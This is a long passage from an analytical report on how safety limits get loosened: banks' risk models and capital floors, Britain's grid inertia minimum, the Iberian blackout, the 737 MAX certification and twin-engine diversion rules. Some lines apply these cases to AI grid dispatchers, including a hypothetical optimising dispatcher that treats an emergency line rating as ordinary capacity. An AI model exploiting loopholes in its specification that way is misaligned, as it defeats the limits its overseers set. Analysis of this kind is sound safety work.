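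The Basel rules of that period penalised violations. A bank multiplied its VaR by at least 3 to find its capital requirement, and the multiplier rose in steps to 4 once it had ten violations in a year. If a bank with normally distributed daily results halved its reported VaR, it would go from two or three violations a year to about 31, and its multiplier would rise to 4. Its requirement would then be 4 × 0.5 = 2 times the true VaR, a third less than the 3 times an honest bank would need. The penalty worked only if a supervisor also rejected the model, as the rules allowed. Sizova, who found underreporting in a larger sample, argues that regulators should set capital requirements and penalties together so that banks gain by reporting truthfully.

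### Evidence in the models' favour

Fixed weights give banks a reason to prefer shaky borrowers, because a loan to a shaky company needs only as much capital as a loan to a sound one but earns more interest. The Cato Institute's *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, a summary of the German study, accepts that tying capital to actual risk removes this distortion. Under the Basel formula, a loan to a company with a 0.1 per cent chance of default needs only about a fifth of the capital of a loan to one with a 5 per cent chance, which is more accurate than a fixed weight if banks estimate the risk honestly.

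Some banks have also overstated their risk. *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, a 2008 study of Canada's six largest banks, found that losses exceeded the banks' estimates on two of 7,354 trading days, when accurate models would have produced about 74 such days. One explanation was that the banks underestimated how far gains in one business would offset losses in another. An office like JPMorgan's could therefore be right that its model overstated risk.

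Banks' risk estimates can differ for reasons other than bias. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) compared the estimates that nine large American banks gave for shared loans. The estimates varied widely, but only a few banks were systematically above or below the rest. *Banking on Disagreement* (Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues) links such differences partly to private information, which a bank may have from its other dealings with the borrower.

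Private information cannot easily explain why a bank's estimates become more favourable when its capital runs short. Plosser and Santos also found that the estimates of banks with little capital explained less of the variation in loan interest rates, whereas better information should have made them explain more. The evidence most plausibly suggests that internal models can measure risk well but become less reliable when the limit starts to cost the bank money. The Canadian banks' caution in data from before the financial crisis is consistent with this. A grid regulator should therefore examine a proposed change to a world model most closely when the current model is limiting profitable business, even if the operator's earlier models were sound.

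### Limits that a favourable model cannot move

After the financial crisis of 2007–09, the Basel committee kept internal models but limited how much they could save. Its leverage ratio requires capital of at least 3 per cent of a bank's total exposure, however safe the bank believes its assets to be. In 2017 the committee added the output floor. A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its own models (*R*<sub>model</sub>) and once with the regulators' standard weights (*R*<sub>standard</sub>), and its requirement is

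$$K = k \times \max(R_{\text{model}},\; 0.725 \times R_{\text{standard}}),$$

where *k* is the required ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets.

A hypothetical bank has £200 billion of assets, which count as £100 billion under the standard risk weights. It must hold capital equal to 10 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. These would come to £85 billion under a model built honestly and £50 billion under one that favoured the bank.

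| Rule | Capital with honest model | Capital with favourable model | Gain from the favourable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | £8.5 billion | £5 billion | £3.5 billion |
| Model and 3% leverage ratio | £8.5 billion | £6 billion | £2.5 billion |
| Model and 72.5% floor | £8.5 billion | £7.25 billion | £1.25 billion |

The floor removes nearly two-thirds of the gain. It also removes any reason to make the model more optimistic once the result is below £72.5 billion, because the bank would save nothing more. The floor works even if the supervisor does not find the flaw in the model.

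The limit penalises banks whose assets really are safe. If £50 billion were the accurate figure, the bank would still need £7.25 billion, and it could swap some of its safest loans for riskier ones that pay more interest without needing more capital. The leverage ratio has this weakness to a greater degree, because it requires as much capital for a government bond as for a loan to a struggling company. Behn and colleagues nonetheless concluded in 2014 that simpler rules might work better, after finding that the German reform had let large banks cut their capital charges and expand at the expense of smaller ones. On a power grid, a similar rule would limit how far any world model could raise a line's permitted load above a simple fixed rating.

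### The floor's own delays

Governments can change the output floor, even though banks cannot change it by revising their models. The 2017 agreement required the floor to reach 72.5 per cent in 2027, but the committee postponed this by a year during the pandemic.

The EU's law took effect in January 2025 with a floor of 50 per cent, which rises to 55 per cent in 2026 and reaches 72.5 per cent in 2030. For the invented bank, a floor of 55 per cent would require £5.5 billion, less than the leverage ratio already does, so for now it would add nothing. Until the end of 2032, the law also lets a bank give loans to companies without a credit rating a standard weight of 65 per cent instead of 100 when it calculates the floor. A loan qualifies if the bank's own model puts the company's chance of default at 0.5 per cent or less, so the floor partly depends on the model it was supposed to constrain.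 With the floor at its full level, a qualifying loan of €100 million would count as €47 million instead of €72.5 million.

Britain's regulator has postponed its version more than once. In January 2025 it moved the start to January 2027, with the full floor due in 2030. It cited competitiveness, growth and uncertainty about American plans. One country's delay can give another a reason to delay, as with the competing developers in ARIA's game.

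The United States is already stricter in one respect, because a 2010 law stops large banks from using their models to go below the standard requirement at all. In 2023, regulators proposed to end internal models for credit risk and to apply the 72.5 per cent floor to the remaining models. They expected the package to raise large banks' capital requirements by about 16 per cent. Banks campaigned hard against it, and in 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision offered to reduce the increase to 9 per cent. In March 2026, regulators withdrew the 2023 proposal and issued new ones, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). *Looser Basel capital rules don't mean a windfall for bank shareholders* (Koyluoglu, 2026) points out that banks' capital burden will fall under the new proposals.

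Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) noted in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that the new plan had no implementation deadline, which makes it harder for banks' risk teams to get the resources to prepare. By 1 December 2026, the Federal Reserve was getting ready to finalise its rules (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*).

American regulators had also relaxed the leverage ratio for the largest banks in November 2025. They argued that a tight ratio discouraged banks from holding and trading government bonds, which are safe but earn little. That is a reasonable objection to a crude limit, but the change is also profitable for the banks. The floor and the leverage ratio suggest that a limit outside the operator's model is harder to get around quietly, but attracts lobbying because its cost is easy to see.

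### Estimates and proofs

A bank's risk model is a statistical estimate, and no program checks a proof about it. Formal verification could have caught JPMorgan's spreadsheet error if engineers had first written down what the formula was meant to calculate, but they could not have used it to determine whether recent price movements were a good guide to the next few months.

The physics in a grid model is better established than a bank's risk estimates, and power lines don't react to an operator's plans as other traders did when they bet against the Whale. But the chance of a rare surge in demand, or of several plants failing together, has to be estimated, much like a bank's default rate, and an operator has the same reason to prefer a low estimate.

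Economists had enough data to detect the bias in banks' estimates because some borrowers default every year and trading losses exceed even an accurate value-at-risk estimate every few months. A grid that almost never fails doesn't produce this much data, so a similar bias could last for decades before anyone could measure it.

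## How have electricity grids changed their safety margins?

Britain's electricity system operator must publish estimates of how often the grid's frequency will leave safe limits and how much it costs to prevent this, and a regulator must approve any change of policy. ARIA proposed grid balancing as one of the first uses for verified AI, and a verified dispatcher would have to obey limits of this kind. The published documents therefore show how such limits have moved under pressure to cut costs. The April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal involved a different limit, on voltage, which left very little margin for error.

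### Frequency, inertia and the loss of one large plant

Alternating current in Britain completes 50 cycles a second, a frequency of 50 hertz (Hz), and the generators in large conventional power stations turn in step with it. If one station fails, the others briefly make up the shortfall from the energy of their own rotation. They slow down, and the frequency falls. Engineers call this stored energy inertia and measure it in gigavolt-ampere seconds (GVA·s). If a grid with inertia *E* suddenly loses Δ*P* gigawatts of supply, its frequency starts to fall at a rate of

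$$R = \frac{50\,\Delta P}{2E} \text{ hertz per second.}$$

More inertia gives other equipment longer to respond. Wind turbines, solar panels and batteries connect to the grid through electronics and normally add no inertia. *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions* (Bell, 2026) explains that any store of energy can replace inertia if it is large enough and responds quickly enough. Batteries now provide much of this response in Britain.

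The frequency should normally stay between 49.5 and 50.5 Hz. After a large loss, the operator tries to keep it above 49.2 Hz. At 48.8 Hz, relays start disconnecting customers automatically to save the rest of the grid. Below 47 Hz, generators may disconnect themselves, and Bell thinks a collapse would then probably be inevitable.

No operator can guard against every combination of failures, so grid standards list the ones it must plan for. The basic rule, called N−1, is that the grid must keep working after losing any one large element, such as a power station or a transmission line. On 9 August 2019, a short circuit on a single British line, which should have been harmless, caused a brief drop in voltage. Two large generators failed to keep running through it, many small ones disconnected as well, and more than a million customers lost power. The grid standard has since required a regular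 Frequency Risk and Control Report.

### Britain's minimum inertia

The operator used to keep at least 140 GVA·s of inertia on the system. According to Utility Week, this was to stop the frequency falling faster than 0.125 Hz per second, the rate at which protective relays would disconnect many small generators. By the formula above, a loss of 700 megawatts would reach that rate. A national programme then helped the generators' owners to replace or reset their relays. NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Supplementary Report* (2026) puts the capacity still at risk at that setting at only 126 megawatts, including an allowance for uncertainty. (NESO, the National Energy System Operator, took over the running of the system in 2024.)

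The main reason for the old limit had largely gone, and the regulator, Ofgem, approved a minimum of 120 GVA·s in June 2023. The operator delayed the change after oscillations disturbed the grid that summer, then made it in two steps in February and June 2024. NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* (2025) found no upward trend in frequency events afterwards, and savings of more than £200 million by January 2025.

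The savings are large because inertia is a by-product of generation, so to get more of it NESO has to pay a gas plant to run and a wind farm to reduce its output. At the prices Bell gives, running one gas plant at 250 megawatts costs £38,750 an hour. NESO is publicly owned and passes such costs on to network users, so the gap between private and social interests is smaller than for the profit-seeking grid company in the margin model. The pressure to reduce margins comes from electricity bills and the government's clean-power targets.

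In 2025, NESO proposed a minimum of 102 GVA·s of inertia. It based this on the largest single loss it expects in future, 1,800 megawatts, the size of the units at the Hinkley Point C nuclear plant. With 90 GVA·s left on the system, that loss would make the frequency fall at 0.5 Hz per second, the fastest rate NESO wanted to allow. Losing the unit would also remove about 12 GVA·s, so the system needs 102 before the failure.

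| Minimum inertia | Yearly cost of frequency control | Modelled risk of falling below 49.2 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| 140 GVA·s | £524 million | 1 in 7.40 years |
| 120 GVA·s | £266 million | 1 in 7.28 years |
| 110 GVA·s | £198 million | 1 in 7.25 years |
| 102 GVA·s | £170 million | 1 in 7.24 years |

The step from 120 to 102 saves £96 million a year. The modelled risk barely changes because NESO would compensate by buying slightly more fast response from batteries, which it estimated would cost an extra £22,000 a year.

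The table leaves out a reserve of battery power that NESO holds on top of its basic requirement. NESO proposed doubling this reserve from 100 to 200 megawatts, for about £1.6 million a year, which would cut the modelled risk at 102 GVA·s from 1 in 13 years to 1 in 23. But NESO could have bought the extra reserve and kept the old inertia limit, so the improvement doesn't justify lowering the limit. A fair test of the inertia cut has to hold the reserve constant, as the table does.

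### A fourfold revision

Ofgem's *FRCR 2024 Authority Decision* (2024) gave the risk of grid frequency falling below 49.2 Hz as 1 in 27 years, with a minimum inertia of 120 GVA·s. A year later, NESO estimated the risk at 1 in 7.3 years with the same minimum, before counting the additional reserve. NESO had reviewed the records for 2019 to 2024 and concluded that large simultaneous failures happen about once every 1.3 years, rather than once every 20 as it had previously assumed. Ofgem had relied on an estimate of the overall risk that was nearly four times too low.

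To support its new figure, NESO cites a March 2025 incident in which three generating units failed at almost the same time, taking about 1.8 gigawatts off the grid. NESO also deserves some credit for raising its own estimate while asking for a looser limit. JPMorgan's new model, by contrast, halved the bank's measured risk when the bank was over its limit.

Ofgem, the regulator, gave inconsistent figures for the risk under the existing policy. Its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2025) put the risk at 1 in 23 years, although in NESO's analysis that was the figure for the proposed policy. Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026) put it at 1 in 7.3 years instead. That figure excludes the 100 megawatts of reserve that NESO already held. With the reserve included, the risk was about 1 in 13 years.

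The estimate for the more serious threshold, 48.8 Hz, depends heavily on an assumed failure rate. NESO's calibration implied that the very largest simultaneous failure happens once in 272 years, but six years of records can't establish such a rate, so NESO assumed once in 30 years. In its model, that failure usually pushes the frequency below 48.8 Hz whatever the minimum inertia, so the modelled risk at that threshold is about 1 in 26 years in every row of the table. The assumption is cautious, but it makes the estimate a poor guide to the effect of lowering inertia.

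### Refusal and approval

The panel that oversees the grid standard backed the proposal by four votes, with three abstentions. Ofgem's own consultation then received 15 responses, which Bell counts as six in favour and nine against. Supporters included the Electricity Storage Network (Regen, 2025), whose industry sells the batteries that replace inertia. A critic writing in KeyFacts Energy called the saving "a drop in the ocean". It is about 1.4 per cent of the £7 billion that balancing cost in 2022/3, or roughly £100 million.

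Ofgem also commissioned the review by Bell, a professor of power systems at the University of Strathclyde. He agreed that NESO could reduce inertia without undue risk, but he could not tell from its publications whether the 1-in-23-year figure was right. NESO's model treats the whole of Britain as a single point, so it cannot show how frequency and voltage differ from place to place after a fault. NESO had already paid the consultancy Accenture for a review, which Bell thought added little. Accenture checked only that NESO had followed its own process, and its remit did not include validating the model's code.

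On 12 December 2025, Ofgem refused to approve the change, mainly because NESO had not explained its assumptions in enough detail. NESO returned in March 2026 with more evidence, including a second consultancy's reproduction of its simulations in different software. Ofgem approved the minimum of 102 GVA·s on 28 May 2026. The refusal led to better evidence and a slower plan, but if NESO's estimate of the savings is right, it also cost consumers up to about £44 million.

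NESO first intended to complete the reduction in five weeks. Under the approved plan, the minimum falls to 110 GVA·s for at least ten weeks and then to 102 for at least another ten, and NESO returns to the previous stage if a significant risk appears. In each stage, NESO aims for at least 20 half-hour periods, or ten hours, of operation in the newly permitted range. A trial this short cannot measure how often the frequency will fall below 49.2 Hz. If that happens once in 23 years, the chance of seeing it in ten weeks is under 1 per cent, and if the risk were four times higher, the chance would still be only about 3 per cent. The trial can test whether the model predicts smaller disturbances correctly, and NESO requires at least one sizeable disturbance for that comparison.

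The grid's last defence is to disconnect customers automatically, and this system was last fully reviewed in 2001. Since then, many solar panels and other small generators have been connected to local networks. Relays that cut off a district now cut off its generators too, which makes disconnection less effective. NESO plans a comprehensive review that starts in 2026 and will probably continue into 2027, so NESO may finish lowering the inertia limit before the review ends.

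### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost power in less than 90 seconds, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, and Digital Substation reports that restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. A panel of 49 experts set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the event as the most severe on the European grid in over 20 years. It was also the first blackout on that grid in which rising voltage and generator disconnections contributed to a cascading failure.

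Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through the grid. Too much damages equipment, so generators disconnect when voltage gets too high. Operators control voltage mainly through reactive power, which flows back and forth in each cycle without delivering net energy. A lightly loaded transmission line produces reactive power, which raises the voltage, and a generator can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the power industry, notes that local solar power leaves Spain's main transmission lines very lightly loaded.

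In the half-hour before the collapse, power on the grid oscillated twice, and operators acted to damp the oscillations. PV Tech's *Over-voltage triggered Iberian blackout* reports that their measures also raised the voltage. Some generators then cut their output quickly and others disconnected. Those that had been absorbing reactive power now absorbed less or none, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. The N−1 rule gives little protection against such a sequence, because each loss makes the next more likely.

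Spain's voltage limit left little room to prevent a mass disconnection of generators during the Iberian power outage. Most of continental Europe keeps its 400-kilovolt lines at or below 420 kilovolts in normal operation, but Spain allows up to 435. Generators there could disconnect at 435 or 440 kilovolts, according to Bayern Innovativ's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* (2026). The margin was therefore zero to 5 kilovolts, or about 1 per cent at most. A limit of 420 would have left a margin of 15 to 20 kilovolts.

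For many years, Spain had also required renewable plants to be capable of controlling voltage, but EPRI found that this capability went unused and that most plants ran at a fixed power factor. In that mode, a plant exchanges reactive power in proportion to its output, regardless of the voltage. If it is absorbing reactive power and its output falls, it absorbs less, even when the grid needs it to absorb more. The system operator was not due to start using the plants' voltage control until the last quarter of 2025.

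People still disagree about who was responsible for the blackout. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, said that conventional power stations had absorbed less reactive power than the rules required, and that some plants had disconnected too early. The power companies replied that Red Eléctrica had scheduled too few stations able to control voltage. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026) reports that ENTSO-E's panel blamed nobody. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* says the panel had struggled to get good data from several Spanish distributors and generating companies. The blackout also fed a political argument about Spain's reliance on renewables and its planned nuclear phase-out, though the government and some experts deny that renewables were to blame (Maturana and Blackburn, 2026).

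ENTSO-E does not list cost-cutting among the causes of the blackout, so the blackout is evidence of how a limit can fail, not of commercial pressure loosening one. Suppose an AI dispatcher in Spain had come with a proof that the voltage would never exceed 435 kilovolts. The proof would have given little protection if generators could disconnect at 435. If the dispatcher's world model had also assumed that plants delivered all the voltage control the rules required, the proof might not have held in the real world.

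### Line ratings that follow the weather

Current heats a transmission line, making the metal expand and the line sag towards the ground, so engineers set a maximum temperature. A traditional fixed rating is the current that would bring the line to that temperature in unfavourable weather, such as a hot day with little wind, so on most days the line could safely carry more.

Suppose a line may not exceed 75°C, and its rating of 1,000 megawatts assumes air at 35°C. Heating grows with the square of the current, and cooling is roughly proportional to the difference in temperature between the line and the air. If we ignore sun and changes in wind, the safe load at air temperature *T* is

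$$P(T) = 1{,}000\sqrt{\frac{75-T}{75-35}} \text{ megawatts.}$$

The line can carry about 1,220 megawatts without exceeding 75°C when the air is 15°C, but only about 870 when the air is 45°C, so the fixed rating would have been unsafe in that heat. An operator that measures the weather gains capacity on cool days and loses some on very hot days, without changing the line's temperature limit. In 2021 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's Order 881 required grid companies to adjust their short-term ratings for air temperature.

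Adjusting the rating to the weather does remove some protection. Under the fixed rating, a fully loaded line on the 15°C day would reach only about 55°C, leaving 20 spare degrees to cover a faulty sensor or an error elsewhere in the model. The optimistic car in the safe-distance example lost its protection in the same way. An operator that also counts on wind to cool a line has to allow for sheltered stretches where the air is still. A sensible design keeps some spare capacity in reserve and returns to a cautious fixed rating whenever the measurements stop or look wrong.

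Operators can also use time as a margin. Bell describes a line that, after a fault, carries more than its continuous rating but stays within its 20-minute rating. This is safe in principle if the operator can reduce the load in time. The optimising dispatcher described earlier misused this kind of exception. The 20-minute rating is safe as an emergency allowance, but a specification would have to limit it explicitly to emergencies to stop a controller from treating it as ordinary capacity.

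### What makes a loosening justified

The best evidence for loosening a limit concerns the reason the limit exists. Britain needed 140 GVA·s of inertia largely because of sensitive relays, and those relays were changed. A line's fixed rating is based on hot weather, and operators can measure the temperature to confirm that a day is cool. In either case, a year without incidents would have been much weaker evidence. Aviation regulators likewise used engine reliability data when they allowed twin-engine aircraft to fly further from an airport over water.

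An operator should also state the risk before and after the change, holding everything else constant, and compare it with a fixed standard. Bell found that NESO's method has no way to judge what probability of each outcome is acceptable, and he recommended an industry-wide discussion to settle this. Without such a figure, a regulator can only ask whether the latest change makes much difference. Ten successive changes that each raised the risk by 10 per cent would multiply it by 2.6, though each might look minor compared with the one before, much as successive depths of O-ring erosion did at NASA.

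Ofgem's refusal shows the value of an independent decision, because NESO had a reasonable case but published better evidence only after Ofgem turned it down. That independent check has to be maintained. In January 2025, NESO put forward options under which the standards panel would be informed of its frequency reports but no longer have to approve them. In March 2026, Ofgem suspended the requirement for that year's report because, according to Energy Live News, the previous one had taken so long that there was no time for the next. Britain is therefore lowering its inertia limit in a year without a new report.

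Relaxing a safety margin is also less dangerous if the operator can reverse it. NESO can quickly restore a higher inertia minimum by paying gas plants to run, as long as the plants still exist. If some close because they no longer earn money from providing inertia, going back to 120 GVA·s could take years. A plan for reversal should therefore cover the equipment needed to return to the old limit and last well beyond a ten-week trial.

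Finally, someone has to check how the limits work together. In Spain, the voltage ceiling, the generators' disconnection settings and the steps operators took against oscillations may each have looked acceptable alone. NESO's single-point model could not reproduce a cascade like Spain's, because it contains no local voltages. Bell warns that a short circuit in Britain could lower voltages and disconnect generators across a region, worsening the fall in frequency, and that this becomes more likely as electronics replace rotating machines. A verifier could search for dangerous combinations of limits far more thoroughly than a committee that reviews one limit at a time, but only if its world model includes the settings at which other companies' equipment disconnects.

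## How do regulators come to loosen or hand over their own rules?

Ofgem could refuse NESO's inertia proposal because it had the authority and had hired its own expert to check the analysis. A regulator can lose that independence in practice while keeping it in law. It may come to favour the companies it oversees, leave a rule unchanged until it no longer fits the industry, or let a company's own staff do the checking. An elected government can also decide to relax the rules.

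### Capture, drift and open deregulation

Regulatory capture means that a regulator serves the industry it oversees at the public's expense. The idea comes largely from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture".

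Stigler's explanation is that producers are few and well informed, while consumers are many and barely notice what a rule costs them. ProMarket (2021) traces this idea to Mancur Olson's work on why small groups organise more easily. In the margin model, after better AI makes capacity more valuable, a grid company that wins its preferred margin gains about £22 million a year. If the extra outage losses fell on ten million households, each would lose about £30 a year on average. The company can afford lawyers to argue for its preferred margin, but no household would hire one to save £30.

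The industries Stigler studied mostly wanted more regulation, aimed at their rivals. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Similarly, an established seller of verified controllers might lobby for certificates that newcomers could not afford. Across the 48 states, Stigler found that weight limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where trucks threatened railways less, and where the roads were better. Better roads are an ordinary public-interest reason for looser limits, which fits the criticism in another ProMarket essay that Stigler overclaims.

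Policy drift can weaken a rule even when the regulator isn't doing anyone a favour. *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker, 2004) defines it as a change in what a policy does without any significant change in its structure. For example, a minimum wage that is not linked to inflation loses value every year. *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2020) reserves the term for rules that stay formally the same, and uses "conversion" when officials reinterpret them. Regulatory drift is broader and also covers exemptions and delegation.

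Companies that benefit from policy drift only have to block updates to a rule, which attracts less attention than repealing it. Suppose a grid's specification requires it to survive the sudden loss of any power station. If data centres then connect to the grid, and all of them switching off at once could cause as much trouble, the specification protects the public less than it did, even though its wording hasn't changed.

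Open deregulation differs from capture because an elected government announces the change and voters know whom to blame. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, for example, Congress told the US nuclear regulator to license reactors more efficiently. An industry may have lobbied hard for such a law, so deregulation is not always easy to distinguish from capture, but opponents can at least contest a decision made in public.

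### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new airliner design, and it has long delegated part of the work to manufacturers. Congress mandated the current programme, as Good Morning America noted. Under it, some Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, check designs on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays them, but they are supposed to put the FAA's interests first.

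Delegating certification work to manufacturers has a practical justification, since the people who know most about a new aircraft are usually the ones designing it. By November 2016, four months before it certified the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The report, written by the committee's Democratic staff after an 18-month investigation, also cites a draft survey of the FAA's safety organisation in which 43 per cent of respondents thought the agency delegated too much.

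### The 737 MAX's flight-control software

Boeing developed the MAX under pressure from a new Airbus model. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled when its nose was very high, so Boeing added software called MCAS. When the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too large, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

In the first design, MCAS worked only at high speed, and only when the angle of attack and the G-force both passed set thresholds. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as a "major" failure, which FAA guidance allows about once in 100,000 flight hours. The guidance allows a catastrophic failure only once in a billion hours, and no single fault may cause one.

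The rating depended on how quickly pilots would react. Federal guidelines assume they respond within four seconds. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds and found the result catastrophic. Boeing repeated this finding in internal documents for years but did not give it to the FAA, and no FAA rule required it to. In the terms of a formal guarantee, one optimistic assumption in the world model set the tolerance and made a second sensor unnecessary.

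Boeing also wanted MAX pilots to need no simulator training. In 2013, a group of its employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an existing system. An authorised representative agreed.

In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised its limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The redesign dropped the G-force condition, so one faulty angle-of-attack sensor could now trigger the software repeatedly. Boeing kept the same hazard rating for MCAS. It had been more careful with a version for an Air Force tanker, which used at least two sensors, activated only once each time, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the stick.

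On the day managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The official agreed, not knowing about the redesign. The House Transportation Committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about it.

The FAA had originally retained approval of the two safety analyses that covered MCAS. It delegated approval of one to Boeing in December 2016 and the other in January 2017, then certified the aircraft in March 2017. An international panel of aviation authorities later found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans to describe the expanded software. It also found that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that did not talk to each other.

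In December 2015, a Boeing employee serving as an authorised representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, a Boeing engineer wrote that a pilot who kept countering the software could end up with the stabiliser badly out of position, but did not consider this a safety problem.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610. The plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same aircraft had the same fault the day before, when a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew how to cut power to the stabiliser. On 10 March 2019, MCAS activated four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed, killing 157 people. Indonesia's investigators concluded that relying on one sensor had made the flight controls vulnerable to a single failure.

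Boeing replied to the committee that it had told the FAA about MCAS many times, by name, and had described it as new. It also said it had disclosed the wider operating range and that FAA staff had seen the expanded version in test flights. The committee accepts that Boeing did not hide MCAS from the FAA, but objects that Boeing presented the software in a way meant to avoid closer scrutiny.

After the first crash, FAA staff reviewed the certification and found gaps in Boeing's information but no breach of the rules. Peter DeFazio, chairman of the House Transportation Committee, called the aircraft "compliant and not safe". Yet a fact sheet on a later bill (House Transportation Committee, 2020) describes the single-sensor design as contrary to an FAA requirement. Both can be true, because the ban on single faults covers only catastrophic failures and Boeing had rated this failure as less severe.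 An inspector who accepted that rating would have found nothing wrong. In the same way, a verifier passes whatever follows from its world model, even if that model is too optimistic.

The committee blamed regulatory capture. Its best evidence is that, on other safety questions, FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. The large share of work that the FAA delegated is weaker evidence, because Congress had required the delegation programme and an understaffed regulator might delegate just as much without favouring anyone.

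### What Congress changed and what the FAA gave back

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, and requires the FAA to approve individual authorised representatives. The FAA must also check assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates certain findings on critical new design features. Doing this for the MAX would have meant examining the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds.

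The law also required modern crew-alerting systems on airliners certified after December 2022. Two more versions of the MAX were going to miss that deadline, so Congress removed it and required other safety improvements instead. The FAA certified one of these versions, the MAX-7, in August 2026. The FAA (2026) said it had carried out or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and safety assessments, and had required changes to the flight-control software and alerts. Boeing had also redesigned the engine anti-ice system, after withdrawing a request for a temporary exemption in 2024.

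The FAA has meanwhile returned a different power to Boeing, the right to certify that each finished aircraft is safe to operate. The approval that failed with MCAS concerned the design, not individual aircraft. The FAA had withdrawn the right to issue these airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. From 29 September 2025, the FAA (2025) let Boeing issue some of them, with Boeing and the agency alternating weeks. Results were comparable in both sets of weeks over eight months of data, and the FAA (2026) then returned the right in full from 20 July 2026.

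Alternating weeks is a good test, because it compares two inspectors in the same factory over the same period. But Boeing's staff presumably knew which weeks were theirs and that the FAA was comparing the results. The test therefore shows that they can be as strict as the FAA, but not that they will stay so once the comparison ends. The FAA will still inspect the factories, and it could also keep certifying a random sample of aircraft itself. The volume of work is growing too, as the FAA has raised its cap on MAX production from 38 aircraft a month to 47 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). It had imposed the cap after a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight in January 2024.

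### Twin-engine flights far from land

The FAA has also loosened a major safety limit with good results. From 1953, American rules kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport at single-engine speed. The FAA allowed 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 in 1988, and in 2011 it approved the Boeing 777 for up to 330.

Longer limits require more reliable engines. Suppose each engine shuts down at random at a rate *r* per hour, a flight lasts *H* hours, and the aircraft needs up to *D* hours to reach an airport on one engine. The chance that one engine fails and the other then fails before landing is at most about

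$$2rH \times rD = 2r^2HD.$$

For a ten-hour flight, the FAA's reliability thresholds give these results:

| Longest diversion | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours | Chance of losing both engines |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.05 | 1 in 10 million flights |
| 3 hours | 0.02 | 1 in 42 million flights |
| 5.5 hours | 0.01 | 1 in 91 million flights |

The permitted diversion nearly triples, but the risk falls by a factor of nine because it depends on the square of the shutdown rate. Airlines got shorter routes while passengers also became safer, whereas the grid company in the margin model used up all of a similar improvement.

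The calculation assumes that the engines fail independently. In 2001, an Air Transat A330 lost both engines over the Atlantic after a fuel leak and glided to the Azores. The rules are meant to limit such shared causes, for instance by restricting maintenance on both engines during the same visit.

Regulators can also tighten a limit they have relaxed. In 2018, after airlines found cracked compressor blades in certain Rolls-Royce engines, the FAA reduced how far Boeing 787s with those engines could fly from a diversion airport, from 330 minutes to 140. If one engine failed, flying for hours at high power on the other might have caused it to fail as well.

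Reliability data can support this kind of loosening because a large fleet has enough engine shutdowns to reveal a worsening trend, even though they are rare for any one aircraft. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, a fleet that logs five million engine hours a year will have about 100. A grid operator has no such record of major blackouts and would have to rely on near misses and equipment failures.

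### The postponed inspection at Davis-Besse

In 2001, inspectors found dangerous cracks in nozzles on top of a reactor in South Carolina. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the owners of similar plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but the agency compromised and let it run until 16 February 2002.

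Workers then found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through more than six inches of steel. A stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick, not designed for the purpose, was holding back the reactor's high-pressure water. NRC analysts later put the chance of core damage during the preceding year at about 6 in 1,000.

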